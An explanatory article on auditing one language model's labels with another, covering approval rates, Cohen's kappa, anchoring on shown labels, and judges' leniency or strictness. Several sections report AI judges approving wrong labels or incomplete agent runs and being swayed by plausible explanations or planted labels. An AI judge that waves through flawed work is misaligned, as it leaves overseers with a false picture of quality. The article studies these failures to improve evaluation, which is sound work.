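# Auditing one language model's labels with another, and how tolerance instructions change the result

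## What an audit by a second model measures

Researchers often use language models to sort items into categories. Suppose a company wants to sort 1,000 customer messages into billing problems, delivery problems, requests to close an account and so on. One model, the annotator, reads each message and assigns a label. A second model, the auditor, reads each message with its label and answers "approve" or "reject". If the auditor approves 939 of the labels, the company reports an approval rate of 93.9%. Readers can easily mistake this figure for the share of labels that are correct.

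That reading is wrong, sometimes by a lot. In the example below, 90% of the labels are correct, but the auditor would still approve 85.5% of the labels if half were wrong.

### Why a model checks the labels

People can check the labels, but they are slow. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) puts the time needed to annotate five language models' comments on students' faulty Python programs at 200 person-hours. There were about 5,060 comments, so each took a little over two minutes. At that pace, 1,000 labels would take one person a working week. A support message is easier to judge than a comment on code, but a company may have a million of them. Model evaluators are much faster. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (Azamnouri, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which a model evaluator cut evaluation time by 96% compared with human experts.

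Using a second model to audit labels grew out of "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a large language model (LLM) grades another model's answers in place of a person. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces the practice to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues on comparing chatbots. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) described it as increasingly common because human evaluation was expensive and slow. Checking a label is similar to grading an answer. In *Beyond ChatGPT*, Widyasari, Lo and Liao (2024) showed one model's diagnosis of a faulty program to a second model and asked the second to revise its own answer if it saw reason to. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four models to check the existing labels of four public datasets and had experts settle the disagreements. They found that between 6%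 and 21% of the sampled labels were wrong.

In Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues' *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025), GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 1,881 utterances from online maths tutoring and then checked one another's labels. The paper's notation for each pairing is verifier(annotator), so Gemini(GPT) means Gemini checking GPT's labels.

People use the second model's verdicts in different ways. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each of 1,047 labels in a medical calculation test five times and flagged the suspect ones for physicians to review. In *Maya a1* (2026), models of the Qwen family had written and filtered every test label, so a Gemma model labelled the same items without seeing Qwen's answers. The two agreed on 94.4% to 99.1% of items, depending on the set, and the paper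 offers those percentages as evidence that the labels are not peculiar to Qwen. Using the percentage itself as evidence requires some arithmetic.

### Two rates and a share

An auditor can reject a correct label or approve a wrong one, and these two errors need separate measures. The true approval rate, v+, is the share of correct labels that the auditor approves, and the true rejection rate, v−, is the share of wrong labels that it rejects. Measuring either rate requires reference labels, which come from people or another trusted source and are used to determine which of the annotator's labels are correct. The purpose of the audit is to estimate g, the share of the annotator's labels that are correct.

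Now pick one label at random. With probability g it is correct, and then the auditor approves it with probability v+, which contributes g·v+ to the approval rate. With probability 1 − g it is wrong. The auditor catches a wrong label with probability v− and so lets it through with probability 1 − v−, which contributes (1 − g)·(1 − v−). Adding the two gives the approval rate P:

P = g·v+ + (1 − g)·(1 − v−)

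The letters come from Jain and colleagues. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation and calls the two rates sensitivity and specificity, as in medical testing.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 support-message labels are correct. This is realistic, since in *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) people agreed with GPT-4o mini's labels on 90.9% to 94.8% of items, depending on the dataset. Suppose also that v+ is 0.96 and v− is 0.25, close to what Jain and colleagues measured for most of 14 models.

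| | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor approves | 864 | 75 | 939 |
| Auditor rejects | 36 | 25 | 61 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The auditor approves 93.9% of the labels. Of the 939 it approves, 864 are correct, so a company that keeps only those raises its accuracy from 90% to 92.0% but still has 75 of its original 100 errors. Of the 61 labels the auditor rejects, 36 are correct and 25 are wrong, so deleting them all would remove more good labels than bad ones.

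With these two rates, the formula becomes P = 0.75 + 0.21·g, so the approval rate depends little on the quality of the labels.

| Share of labels that are correct (g) | Approval rate (P) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 96.0% |
| 90% | 93.9% |
| 70% | 89.7% |
| 50% | 85.5% |
| 0% | 75.0% |

A ten-point drop in quality lowers the approval rate by about two points. Lee and colleagues give the limiting case of a judge with v+ = 1 and v− = 0, which approves everything, so its approval rate is always 100%. They also point out that the approval rate can understate quality. The auditor in the example would approve only 96% of perfect labels, and its approval rate overstates quality only when g is below about 95%. For a stricter judge, with v+ = 0.9 and v− = 0.7, that threshold is 75%. Anyone with good estimates of v+ and v− can solve the formula for g, but an audit alone does not produce those estimates.

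They also depend on the accuracy of the reference labels. Ahtisham and colleagues built theirs by having one author and Gemini 2.5 Flash code the same transcripts. If the two agreed, their label became the reference. They disagreed on 501 of the 1,881 utterances, and an outside reviewer, who did not know which label came from whom, sided with Gemini in 53% of those cases. Because the categories are so hard to tell apart, some of the auditor's apparent errors may be errors in the reference.

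### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Papers that do have reference labels often reduce the comparison to raw agreement, the share of verdicts that match the reference. In the example, the auditor is right about 864 correct labels and 25 wrong ones, so raw agreement is 88.9%. An auditor that approved every label unread would score 90.0%. When nearly all labels are correct, an auditor can match the reference nearly all the time without being able to tell a wrong label from a right one. Jain and colleagues found that only about 7.5% of the comments in their data were invalid, and that high overall accuracy hid how few of those the models caught.

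Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is meant to discount this kind of agreement. It starts from how often two labellers would agree if each kept its own overall mix of answers but handed them out with no regard to the item. The auditor approves 93.9% of labels, and the reference counts 90% as correct. By chance alone they would coincide on "good" for 0.939 × 0.900 = 0.845 of the items and on "bad" for 0.061 × 0.100 = 0.006, together 0.851. Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, divided by the most that was possible beyond it:

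kappa = (0.889 − 0.851) / (1 − 0.851) ≈ 0.25

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The auditor that approves everything gets exactly 0.

The same effect occurs with human labellers. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who each judged, from the left eyes of 60 dogs, whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but 52 of those agreements were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rebalanced the data to 27 shared "yes" and 26 shared "no" answers, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

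A single average can also hide one bad category. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 relabel 24,434 chest-scan reports for 18 abnormalities and compared the resulting 439,812 labels with the existing ones. Overall agreement was 96.4% and kappa was 0.884, but for enlarged lymph nodes agreement was 79.4% and kappa was only 0.309. Radiologists then reviewed 99 of the lymph-node disagreements in which only one side could be right, and they sided with GPT-5.4 in 91. The low kappa therefore reflected a real fault, mostly in the existing labels. The radiologists' review was needed to show this because kappa measures agreement without indicating which labeller is correct.

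Kappa can be low for a good auditor when nearly all the labels are correct. An auditor with v+ = 0.96 and v− = 0.90 has a kappa of 0.77 if 90% of the labels are correct, but 0.30 if 99% are. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* links it to cases where one outcome is very common or a rater leans heavily towards one answer. Both conditions hold when an agreeable model audits decent labels. Thakur and colleagues replaced kappa with Scott's pi in a later version of their paper because of kappa's known theoretical problems. Scott's pi also corrects for chance, but it still depends on how common each answer is. Kappa is best read alongside separate figures for v+ and v−, which show both kinds of auditor error.

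### The same answer and the right answer

Authors sometimes defend an auditor by running it again and showing that its verdicts hardly change. Consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because an auditor that approves every label is also perfectly consistent.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured both consistency and agreement with human scores. Two models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and nine people scored the same answers. Meta's LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and were on average 23 points too high. The people's scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. Both models were old and small by 2026 standards, so the gap may be a different size for stronger models.

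The pattern also appears in models of other sizes. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for repeatability while clearly favouring answers in a particular position. Their choices were 19 and 13 points away from an even split. A judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. All these runs used temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output and so makes high repeatability easier to achieve. Earlier work they cite found that judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, and as little as 70% at temperature 1. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a sharper test, which is to change the thing the judge is supposed to measure. Judges that scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when they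 should scored only 0.319 for changing it when they should.

Repeating the audit and taking a majority vote makes the verdict steadier, but not necessarily more accurate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a vote needed 11 runs, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 runs, but the 50-run verdict is itself only the answer the model gives most often. Voting gains little when the model is already steady. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, Shrestha (2026) had GPT-4o mini decide whether pairs of shop listings described the same product. It gave identical answers in all five runs on 99% of the pairs, and voting raised its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true matches found, from 0.969 to 0.974 with five times as many runs. On a separate task, the same model checked brand names, about half of which Shrestha had swapped. It was right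 83.6% of the time, and its errors included accepting wrong names that were unfamiliar but plausible. Shrestha did not repeat the runs there, but voting would probably not fix those errors, because the model would probably accept the same names again.

Voting can even make an audit worse. In the example of the 1,000 support messages, if each run independently has a 75% chance of approving each wrong label and a 96% chance of approving each correct one, a majority vote over three runs approves about 84 of the 100 wrong labels, up from 75 with a single run. This happens because voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely. The vote also approves about 896 of the 900 correct labels, so the overall approval rate rises from 93.9% to 98.0% even though the labels are the same.

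## What the auditor sees and what it is asked to do

An auditor's true approval and rejection rates depend on its task as well as on the model. Suppose a customer writes, "You charged me twice, so please close my account." The company's rules require labeling each message by what the customer wants done, so this is a request to close an account, but the annotator labels it a billing problem. An auditor that receives the message with that label has to decide whether the label fits, and it partly does. An auditor that receives only the message has to choose from the full list of categories, and may well pick the right one. The same model can therefore approve a label it would not have chosen.

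Researchers use five main designs.

| Design | What the auditor receives | What comes out | Errors that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a shown label | Item, category definitions, label | Approve or reject | Wrong labels that look plausible |
| Checking a label with reasons | The same, plus the annotator's explanation | Approve or reject | Wrong labels with a convincing explanation |
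| Keeping or revising | Item, definitions, label, sometimes the explanation | The old label or a new one | Correct labels that the auditor spoils |
| Blind relabelling | Item and definitions | A second label, to compare with the first | Errors that both models make |
| Reconstruction | The label and a rough description of the text | New texts, to compare with the original | A category misread in both labelling and writing |

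### How a shown label pulls the verdict

Psychologists call it anchoring when a value people see first shifts their later judgement toward it. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The group that saw 10 said 25%, and the group that saw 65 said 45%.

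Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, looked for the same effect in language models. One of their experiments comes close to comparing a label check with blind relabelling on the same items. A small model, Llama 3 8B, had sorted marketing messages into three categories (compliant, drifting and prohibited), and people had supplied the correct labels. GPT-4.1 then judged the 222 messages that Llama had got wrong, once without Llama's label and once with it. Converted from percentages to messages, the results were:

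| GPT-4.1's answer | Llama's label hidden | Llama's wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's wrong label again | 146 | 181 |
| The correct label | 48 | 25 |
| The third label | 28 | 16 |

GPT-4.1 disagreed with 76 of the 222 wrong labels when they were hidden and 41 when they were shown, so showing the label cut the true rejection rate from 34% to 18%. Blind relabelling caught more errors but still missed two thirds of them, because GPT-4.1 made the same mistakes without seeing the labels. It would also have raised false alarms on 52 of another 219 messages, all of which Llama had labelled correctly.

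Kapetanovic and colleagues also planted a wrong label beside each of those 219 messages. GPT-4.1's accuracy dropped from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it switched to the planted label on 17 of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly on its own.

In the experiment, GPT-4.1 was not asked to judge the earlier label, as it would be in an ordinary audit. The label appeared in a block of background information, along with an attempt number and a note that the message was a revision. The revision note alone made almost no difference, so the label probably caused most of the effect. An auditor asked to scrutinise the label might be less influenced by it, or might rely on it more. The data also come from one company and one model from early 2025.

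A warning to disregard the background information stopped the planted labels from lowering accuracy, which was 74.4% with or without them. But on the messages that Llama had got wrong, showing its label still reduced the share that GPT-4.1 corrected from 29.7% to 22.5%. Such a warning makes little sense in a label check, because the auditor has to consider the label to judge it.

Anchoring can also make a judge stricter. In the same paper, eight models scored 20 fixed texts out of 5, sometimes after seeing a randomly chosen low score presented as the result of an earlier attempt. Seven of the eight gave lower scores when they saw it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell by 22 points. Anchoring pulls a judge towards whatever score or label it is shown. In a label audit, the auditor is shown the label awaiting approval, so anchoring favours approval.

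People can be influenced in the same way. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions anchored crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous labelling task, and *WhoSaidIt* (2026) revealed the model's labels only after its annotators had recorded their own. The effect isn't always large. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a model's emotion labels on 40 pieces of text and agreed with 70% to 80% of them. When the labels were hidden, agreement fell only slightly, and the work took about 50% longer. That extra time is one reason to show the label to human checkers, but it matters much less when the auditor is a model.

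### What the annotator's reasons add

Some audits also give the auditor the annotator's explanation for each label. This is reasonable because an explanation can point to a detail that the auditor would have missed, and a bad one can reveal that the label is wrong. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) had a Chinese commercial model write explanations for labels it was given, and noticed that wrong labels led to repetitive and incoherent explanations.

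But models can also write good explanations for wrong answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge proposed answers to 180 questions about images. The models saw each answer once on its own and once with a short explanation by GPT-5.4 mini. On average, the explanation cut the share of wrong answers that the models rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%. It also raised the share of correct answers that they approved from 76.7% to 87.4%.

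When an auditor approves more of both the correct and the wrong answers, its threshold has probably dropped, meaning that it needs less support before it accepts an answer. Cai and colleagues measured the threshold separately from discrimination, which is how well the judge tells correct answers from wrong ones. The threshold moved clearly towards acceptance, and average discrimination showed no clear change. If 90% of the answers were correct, these rates would give an overall approval rate of 74.8% without explanations and 85.7% with them, so a company could raise its approval rate by about eleven points by attaching explanations to the same labels.

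The judges responded to the content of the explanations. They were more likely to reject an answer when its explanation came from a different question, and slightly more likely when the explanation was generic. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Telling the judge to be cautious, or to solve the question itself first, gave only limited protection that varied by model. These results are for answers about images, and the effect on text labels may be larger or smaller.

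For text, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* that seeing the reasoning behind an answer affected weaker and stronger judges differently. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions, only 23.2% of them correctly, and other models judged the answers with and without its reasoning. The paper reports false approvals as a share of all the questions, so the figures here are recalculated as shares of the wrong answers. Llama 3.1 70B approved 58% of the wrong answers when it saw the answer alone and 74% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's approvals of wrong answers fell from 29% to 8% with the reasoning, but its rejections of correct answers rose from 9% to 44%. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the reasoning, every judge became more likely to approve wrong answers. Reasons seem to help when the auditor can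 find the faults in them, which is harder when the annotator is better.

### Keeping or revising the label

An auditor can also be told to replace any label it thinks is wrong. This yields a finished dataset, but the improvement in accuracy is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many new errors the auditor introduced. If an auditor corrects 60 of the 100 wrong support-message labels and spoils 40 of the 900 correct ones, accuracy rises from 90% to 92% despite the 40 new errors.

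The auditor may also take its replacement label from the other labels it is shown. In *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), four models labelled the main argument of 40 public comments on a food regulation, then saw one another's labels and could revise their own. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each changed nine labels, every time to a reading that another model had already given. Llama 3.3 70B changed 17, 12 of them to new readings. Najera and colleagues counted the changes but did not judge whether they were improvements.

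In the tutoring study introduced earlier, Ahtisham and colleagues did measure improvement. The utterances came from 30 chat sessions between volunteer tutors and secondary-school pupils. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude each labelled every tutor utterance with one of eleven "moves", such as giving praise, giving a hint or prompting (asking a question that moves the problem forward). Each model then reviewed its own labels and those of the other two, giving three self-checks and six cross-model pairs. In the cross-model pairs, the auditor received the utterance, the category definitions, the first label and the annotator's reason for it, then kept or replaced the label.

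The unchecked labels agreed poorly with the reference, with a mean kappa of 0.32. Praise and emotional support, which have recognisable wording, scored above 0.60, while prompting and two other moves that depend on the tutor's intention often scored below 0.20. The mean rose to 0.64 after a model checked its own labels and to 0.44 after another model checked them.

In the cross-model pairs, results depended on which model verified the other's labels, so the notation verifier(annotator) distinguishes the two roles. In Gemini(Claude), Gemini reviews Claude's labels and makes the final decision, and Claude(Gemini) reverses the roles. Gemini(Claude) raised agreement on the moves that involve reasoning, while Claude(Gemini) often did worse. Ahtisham and colleagues attribute such differences to how strict each verifier was. That is plausible, since a strict auditor can correct many labels when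 the first ones are bad but can introduce many errors when they are good. Kappa alone can't confirm this explanation because it doesn't distinguish corrections from new errors.

Gemini had chosen about 87.5% of the reference labels, counting both those on which it agreed with the human coder and the disputes it won. Ahtisham and colleagues see no evidence of bias, because Gemini did not do much better than the other models as an annotator, but that comparison uses the unchecked labels. After self-checking, Gemini had the highest mean kappa, 0.77, as one would expect if checking moved its labels closer to its own earlier choices. This can't be the whole explanation for the high kappas after self-checking, since GPT-5 reached 0.73 with no part in the reference.

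The means for self-checking are also inconsistent. The paper reports an overall mean of 0.64 and puts all three models above 0.60, with Gemini at 0.77 and GPT-5 at 0.73. But a mean of 0.64 would require Claude to be at about 0.42, and if Claude were above 0.60, the mean would be at least 0.70. The paper's mean for all nine checked conditions is 0.51, which is consistent with a self-checking mean of 0.64. A self-checking mean of 0.70 would raise it to about 0.53, so the error is more likely in the figures for single models.

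According to one passage, Claude(GPT) lowers agreement on several moves, while another lists it among the pairs that consistently improve agreement on reasoning moves. Both could be true of different moves, but a reader can't tell whether the pairing is worth using.

The study also has no condition in which a model labels the utterances a second time without seeing the first label. Part of the gain may come from the second reading alone, and the design can't show whether seeing the first label helped or hurt.

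The main finding holds, but in a weaker form. An auditor that kept every label would have left kappa at 0.32, so these auditors changed many labels, and on average the changes brought the labels closer to the reference. The same two models gave different results depending on which one checked the other's labels. Self-checking had a large advantage over cross-checking, but this rests on three averages. One is in doubt, and another comes from the model that helped to write the reference. Claude 3 Sonnet was also more than a year older than the other two models, and it took part in four of the six cross-model pairs. The result is weak evidence that models in general should check their own work, and whether a different model makes different errors is a separate question. The claims about particular pairs are too uncertain to guide the choice of auditor.

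### Blind relabelling

Blind relabelling hides the first label so it can't anchor the auditor. The auditor labels the item from scratch, and a program counts how often the two labels match. This match rate replaces the approval rate. In *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), for example, gpt-5-mini decided whether pairs of passages from US rulemaking documents matched. Claude Sonnet scored 1,000 of the pairs and agreed with gpt-5-mini on 92.9%. Like any raw agreement rate, that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the pairs truly match.

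A high match rate can also reflect a reading that models share and people don't. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), GPT-5.1 labelled a body of arguments by type of proposition, and GLM-5.2 then labelled all of it again. The two models had a kappa of 0.751. On a sample of 100 items, GPT-5.1's kappa with two human annotators was 0.454 and 0.683, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.450. On persuasion strategies, the models again agreed more closely (0.817) than GPT-5.1 did with either person (0.570 and 0.735). The paper's conclusion that GPT-5.1 performs within the range of human variation is fair, but the agreement between the models adds less support than its size suggests, because part of it may come from habits that both models have.

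People can also do the blind relabelling. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (Ferreira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) describes a Brazilian government platform where citizens submit policy proposals. A local model, gemma3:12b, had sorted about 10,000 proposals into 36 categories, and the project used those labels for roughly six months. Three experts then labelled 200 proposals without seeing the model's labels. At least two experts agreed on 159 of them, and the model matched the majority on only 50.3% of those. The other 41 had no majority, so the categories were part of the difficulty.

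When the two labels differ, blind relabelling does not show which one is wrong. Replacing the first label with the second swaps one model's errors for another's. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested this with a model that approves or rejects new cases after seeing similar past ones. When a quarter of the past labels were deliberately flipped, the false labels shifted new decisions by an estimated 15.7 points. A verifier that decided the past cases again without seeing their labels reduced the shift by only 31% to 50%, though the uncertainty was wide enough to include no reduction. This was partly because the verifier made errors of its own. Even when no past labels had been flipped, using a verifier changed 22% to 30% of new decisions, compared with 15% from just rerunning the system.

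Shi and colleagues had three commercial models judge the labels in 34 Chinese datasets. They kept the labels that matched the majority judgment and had people review the rest. This saves a great deal of work, but if two of the models agree with a wrong label, nobody reviews it.

*Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) uses a method between showing the label and hiding it. The prompt includes the item under audit, with its label, among several labelled examples, and the model must then label that item again. The model could easily copy the label, so a different answer suggests that the label conflicts with the model's own reading. The method then replaces the original label with the model's. This seems well suited to catching glaring errors, but the model may easily copy a wrong label that is plausible.

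### Reconstructing the text from its label

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, Hansen (2026) proposes a test based on the idea that if a label captures something real about a text, a model should be able to write similar texts from the label. The test needs neither human labels nor an auditor's opinion.

In this test, a model labels a passage, for example as negative in tone, and then writes many new passages from that label. The prompt also gives the document's type and its general subject, style and length. A separate program turns each passage into a list of numbers and measures how similar the new passages are to the original, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. To find out how much similarity to expect, Hansen repeats the comparison, replacing the original with passages that the model wrote from the same label, which are correctly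 labeled by construction. If the original scores lower than nearly all of these passages, the test rejects the label.

Two preliminary checks guard against circular reasoning. When the model labels a passage it has just written, it should assign the same label it wrote the passage from, and passages written from different labels should differ clearly. If either check fails, the test is inconclusive.

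Hansen tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five financial texts. One was a passage from a bank's annual report about how a downturn could hurt its clients, which the model labelled negative. The average similarity was 0.623 and the cut-off was 0.621, so the label barely passed. Passages written as negative and passages written as neutral had an average similarity of 0.60 to each other, so most of the similarity seems to come from the shared subject and only a few hundredths from the label.

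The test did catch one clear error. The model had wrongly decided that the same passage discussed investments, and the similarity was 0.55, below the cut-off of 0.59. But the test also rejected some sensible labels, such as one saying that part of an earnings call discussed technology, although the speaker mentions "advanced technology and tools". It handled fine distinctions poorly. When Hansen used a five-step scale of tone, the model gave the label "mostly negative" to only 5% to 7% of the passages it had written to be mostly negative.

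No check catches a labeling error that the model repeats when it writes. For example, if the model swaps positive and negative in both tasks, the new passages will resemble the originals and the wrong labels will pass. Hansen considers this highly unlikely because the two errors must cancel exactly. That seems right for positive and negative tone, but it is a less safe assumption for similar categories defined by a researcher, such as "prompting" and "probing student thinking" in the tutoring data. A model that confuses those two definitions when it labels could easily confuse them in the same way when it writes.

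## Why auditors approve wrong labels without being told to

In the support-message example, the auditor rejects only a quarter of the wrong labels, although its prompt contains no instruction to be tolerant. The example takes its rates from an experiment that Jain and colleagues published in October 2025. Fourteen models each wrote comments to help secondary-school students fix 366 faulty Python programs, and each model then judged all the comments, including its own. Human experts labelled the 5,973 comments from six of the models and found 453 (about 7.5%) invalid. Of these, 362 gave wrong advice and 91 referred to code that was not in the student's program.

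Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid comments and rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true rejection rate, 53.5%, but also the lowest true approval rate, 83.8%. At those rates it would catch about 242 of the 453 invalid comments and wrongly reject about 894 of the 5,520 valid ones. It would approve about 81% of all the comments, although 92.4% were valid. A typical judge would approve about 94%, which is closer to the share that were valid, even though it would miss most of the invalid comments.

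The prompt's instructions did not encourage leniency. The judge had to identify the student's mistakes and compare the program with a corrected version before classifying each comment, and the prompt included a warning that comments might be invalid. But the only verdict in the prompt's worked example is "valid", which could make a model more likely to approve comments. Jain and colleagues did not test the prompt without this example. The results are also limited to judges from 2024 and 2025 and to one kind of task.

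### Newer judges on a different task

More recent models have done better on another task, though most still err towards approval. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by clicking, typing and running commands. Each judge read the agent's notes and actions, saw the last five screenshots and decided whether the agent had completed its task. Three people independently labelled each of the 1,019 runs, and senior reviewers settled their disagreements. The agent had failed in 57% of the runs.

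Sun and colleagues also picked out 284 hard runs, mostly ones the human annotators had disagreed on. The table gives the true approval and rejection rates for five of the judges and the median for all 27.

| Judge | Successes approved, all runs | Failures rejected, all runs | Successes approved, hard runs | Failures rejected, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
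| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.5% | 74.0% | 90.7% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |
| Median of 27 judges | 95.5% | 79.2% | 83.7% | 43.9% |

Across all the runs, 26 of the 27 judges caught more than half of the failures, but on the hard runs 17 judges approved more than half of them. The hard runs overstate how often a judge would miss an ordinary failure, but they resemble the cases a company most needs to audit. Every judge's most common error was passing an incomplete task, which made up two thirds of all errors. The judges made this error despite a strict rule in the prompt that any answer the agent had not obtained or checked on the computer counted as a failure, even if it was right.

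The better results must be due partly to the task, not only to newer models. GPT-4o rejected 69.0% of the failed runs, while none of the 14 judges of student feedback, which included GPT-4o, rejected that large a share of the invalid comments.

Leniency was already a known problem. In 2024, Thakur and colleagues modelled each verdict as either sound or a guess, and estimated that seven of eight judges, when guessing, said "correct" more than half the time. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models, the three best judges made about 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. That figure is weaker evidence than the share of wrong answers they rejected, because it also depends on how many wrong answers they saw.

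### Judges that are too strict

Some judges instead tend to reject correct answers. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer questions about South Korean fire-safety law and then grade its own answers against official ones from the National Fire Agency. Human graders considered 72.0% of the answers correct. Measured against their grades, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. It therefore approved 85.0% of the correct answers (its true approval rate) and rejected 96.8% of the incorrect ones (its true rejection rate).

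The prompt probably contributed to this strictness. Its question was whether each answer was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official one. GPT-4o tended to reject correct answers that were less specific than the official answer, and some that were more detailed.

Some judges are strict even without reference answers. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used human-written programs from a beginners' contest, 200 correct and 200 incorrect in each of five programming languages. The judges saw only the task and the program. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards approval, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B leaned towards rejection.

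Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved only 64.2% of the correct Python programs and rejected 80.7% of the incorrect ones. It had also judged the student feedback, where no model approved fewer than 83.8% of the valid comments or rejected more than 53.5% of the invalid ones. The same model was therefore strict on one programming task and much more lenient on another. GPT-4o's results vary even more:

| What GPT-4o judged | Correct cases approved | Wrong cases rejected |
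|---|---|---|
| Fire-safety answers, with the official answer | 85.0% | 96.8% |
| Computer-use runs, all | 96.8% | 69.0% |
| Python programs, without a reference solution | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| Computer-use runs, hard | 90.7% | 17.2% |

OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4o, and the prompts differed too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the task. But it shows that a true rejection rate measured on one task may not hold on another.

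Judges can also do well when they have a source to check against. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges compared answers with source passages, and people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge had found a real error that the study's labels did not cover, and none of the 25 was a clear false alarm. Among the sampled answers counted as error-free, at most about 10% were likely to contain an error that the judge had missed. This is hard to reconcile with a judge that approves nearly everything, although it does not measure the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected.

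A low true rejection rate doesn't always mean that the auditor is lenient. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), two small models checked whether answers relied on clauses that had since been replaced. When the registry of replacements was incomplete and wrongly listed a replaced clause as still in force, Qwen2.5 14B caught only 7% of the faulty answers, but it also rejected about 25% of comparable correct ones. A Gemma model caught 31% of the faulty answers and rejected 43% of the correct ones. Both models rejected some answers but were bad at telling right from wrong when given a misleading record. These results cover only nine clauses.

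### Whether models lean towards "yes"

People answering surveys tend to agree with a statement regardless of what they believe, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. If language models had the same habit, an auditor might approve a label simply because the prompt asks whether it is correct.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version of a question offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". Braun also asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" An acquiescent model would accept the statement more often when asked whether it agreed.

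In English, the models accepted an answer less often when asked whether they agreed with it. GPT-4o chose the option equivalent to "yes" in 2,129 of 3,394 neutral questions (63%), but said "yes" to only 1,417 (42%) when asked whether it agreed. Braun concludes that models tend to answer "no", whether that expresses agreement or disagreement.

The answers to "Do you disagree?" suggest instead that the models leaned towards rejecting the statement in English, whichever word that required. Here "no" means accepting the statement, so GPT-4o would have said "no" 2,129 times if it had kept to its neutral answers. It did so only 1,476 times. Braun counts this as an increase because he compares it with the 1,265 neutral answers that rejected the statement. Compared with the neutral answers that have the same meaning, all five models accepted the statement less often in every English version. There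 was no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* also found that models lean negative when judging value statements and the sentiment of texts. A general habit of saying "yes" is therefore unlikely to explain lenient audits. Models might still defer more to another model's finished work than to a bare statement. Braun's questions did not present the statement as anyone's work, and they required a one-word answer.

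### Training to be agreeable

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, this training could make a model reluctant to reject someone's work. Jain and colleagues found a high true approval rate combined with a low true rejection rate, which they call "agreeableness bias". They did not test whether training causes it.

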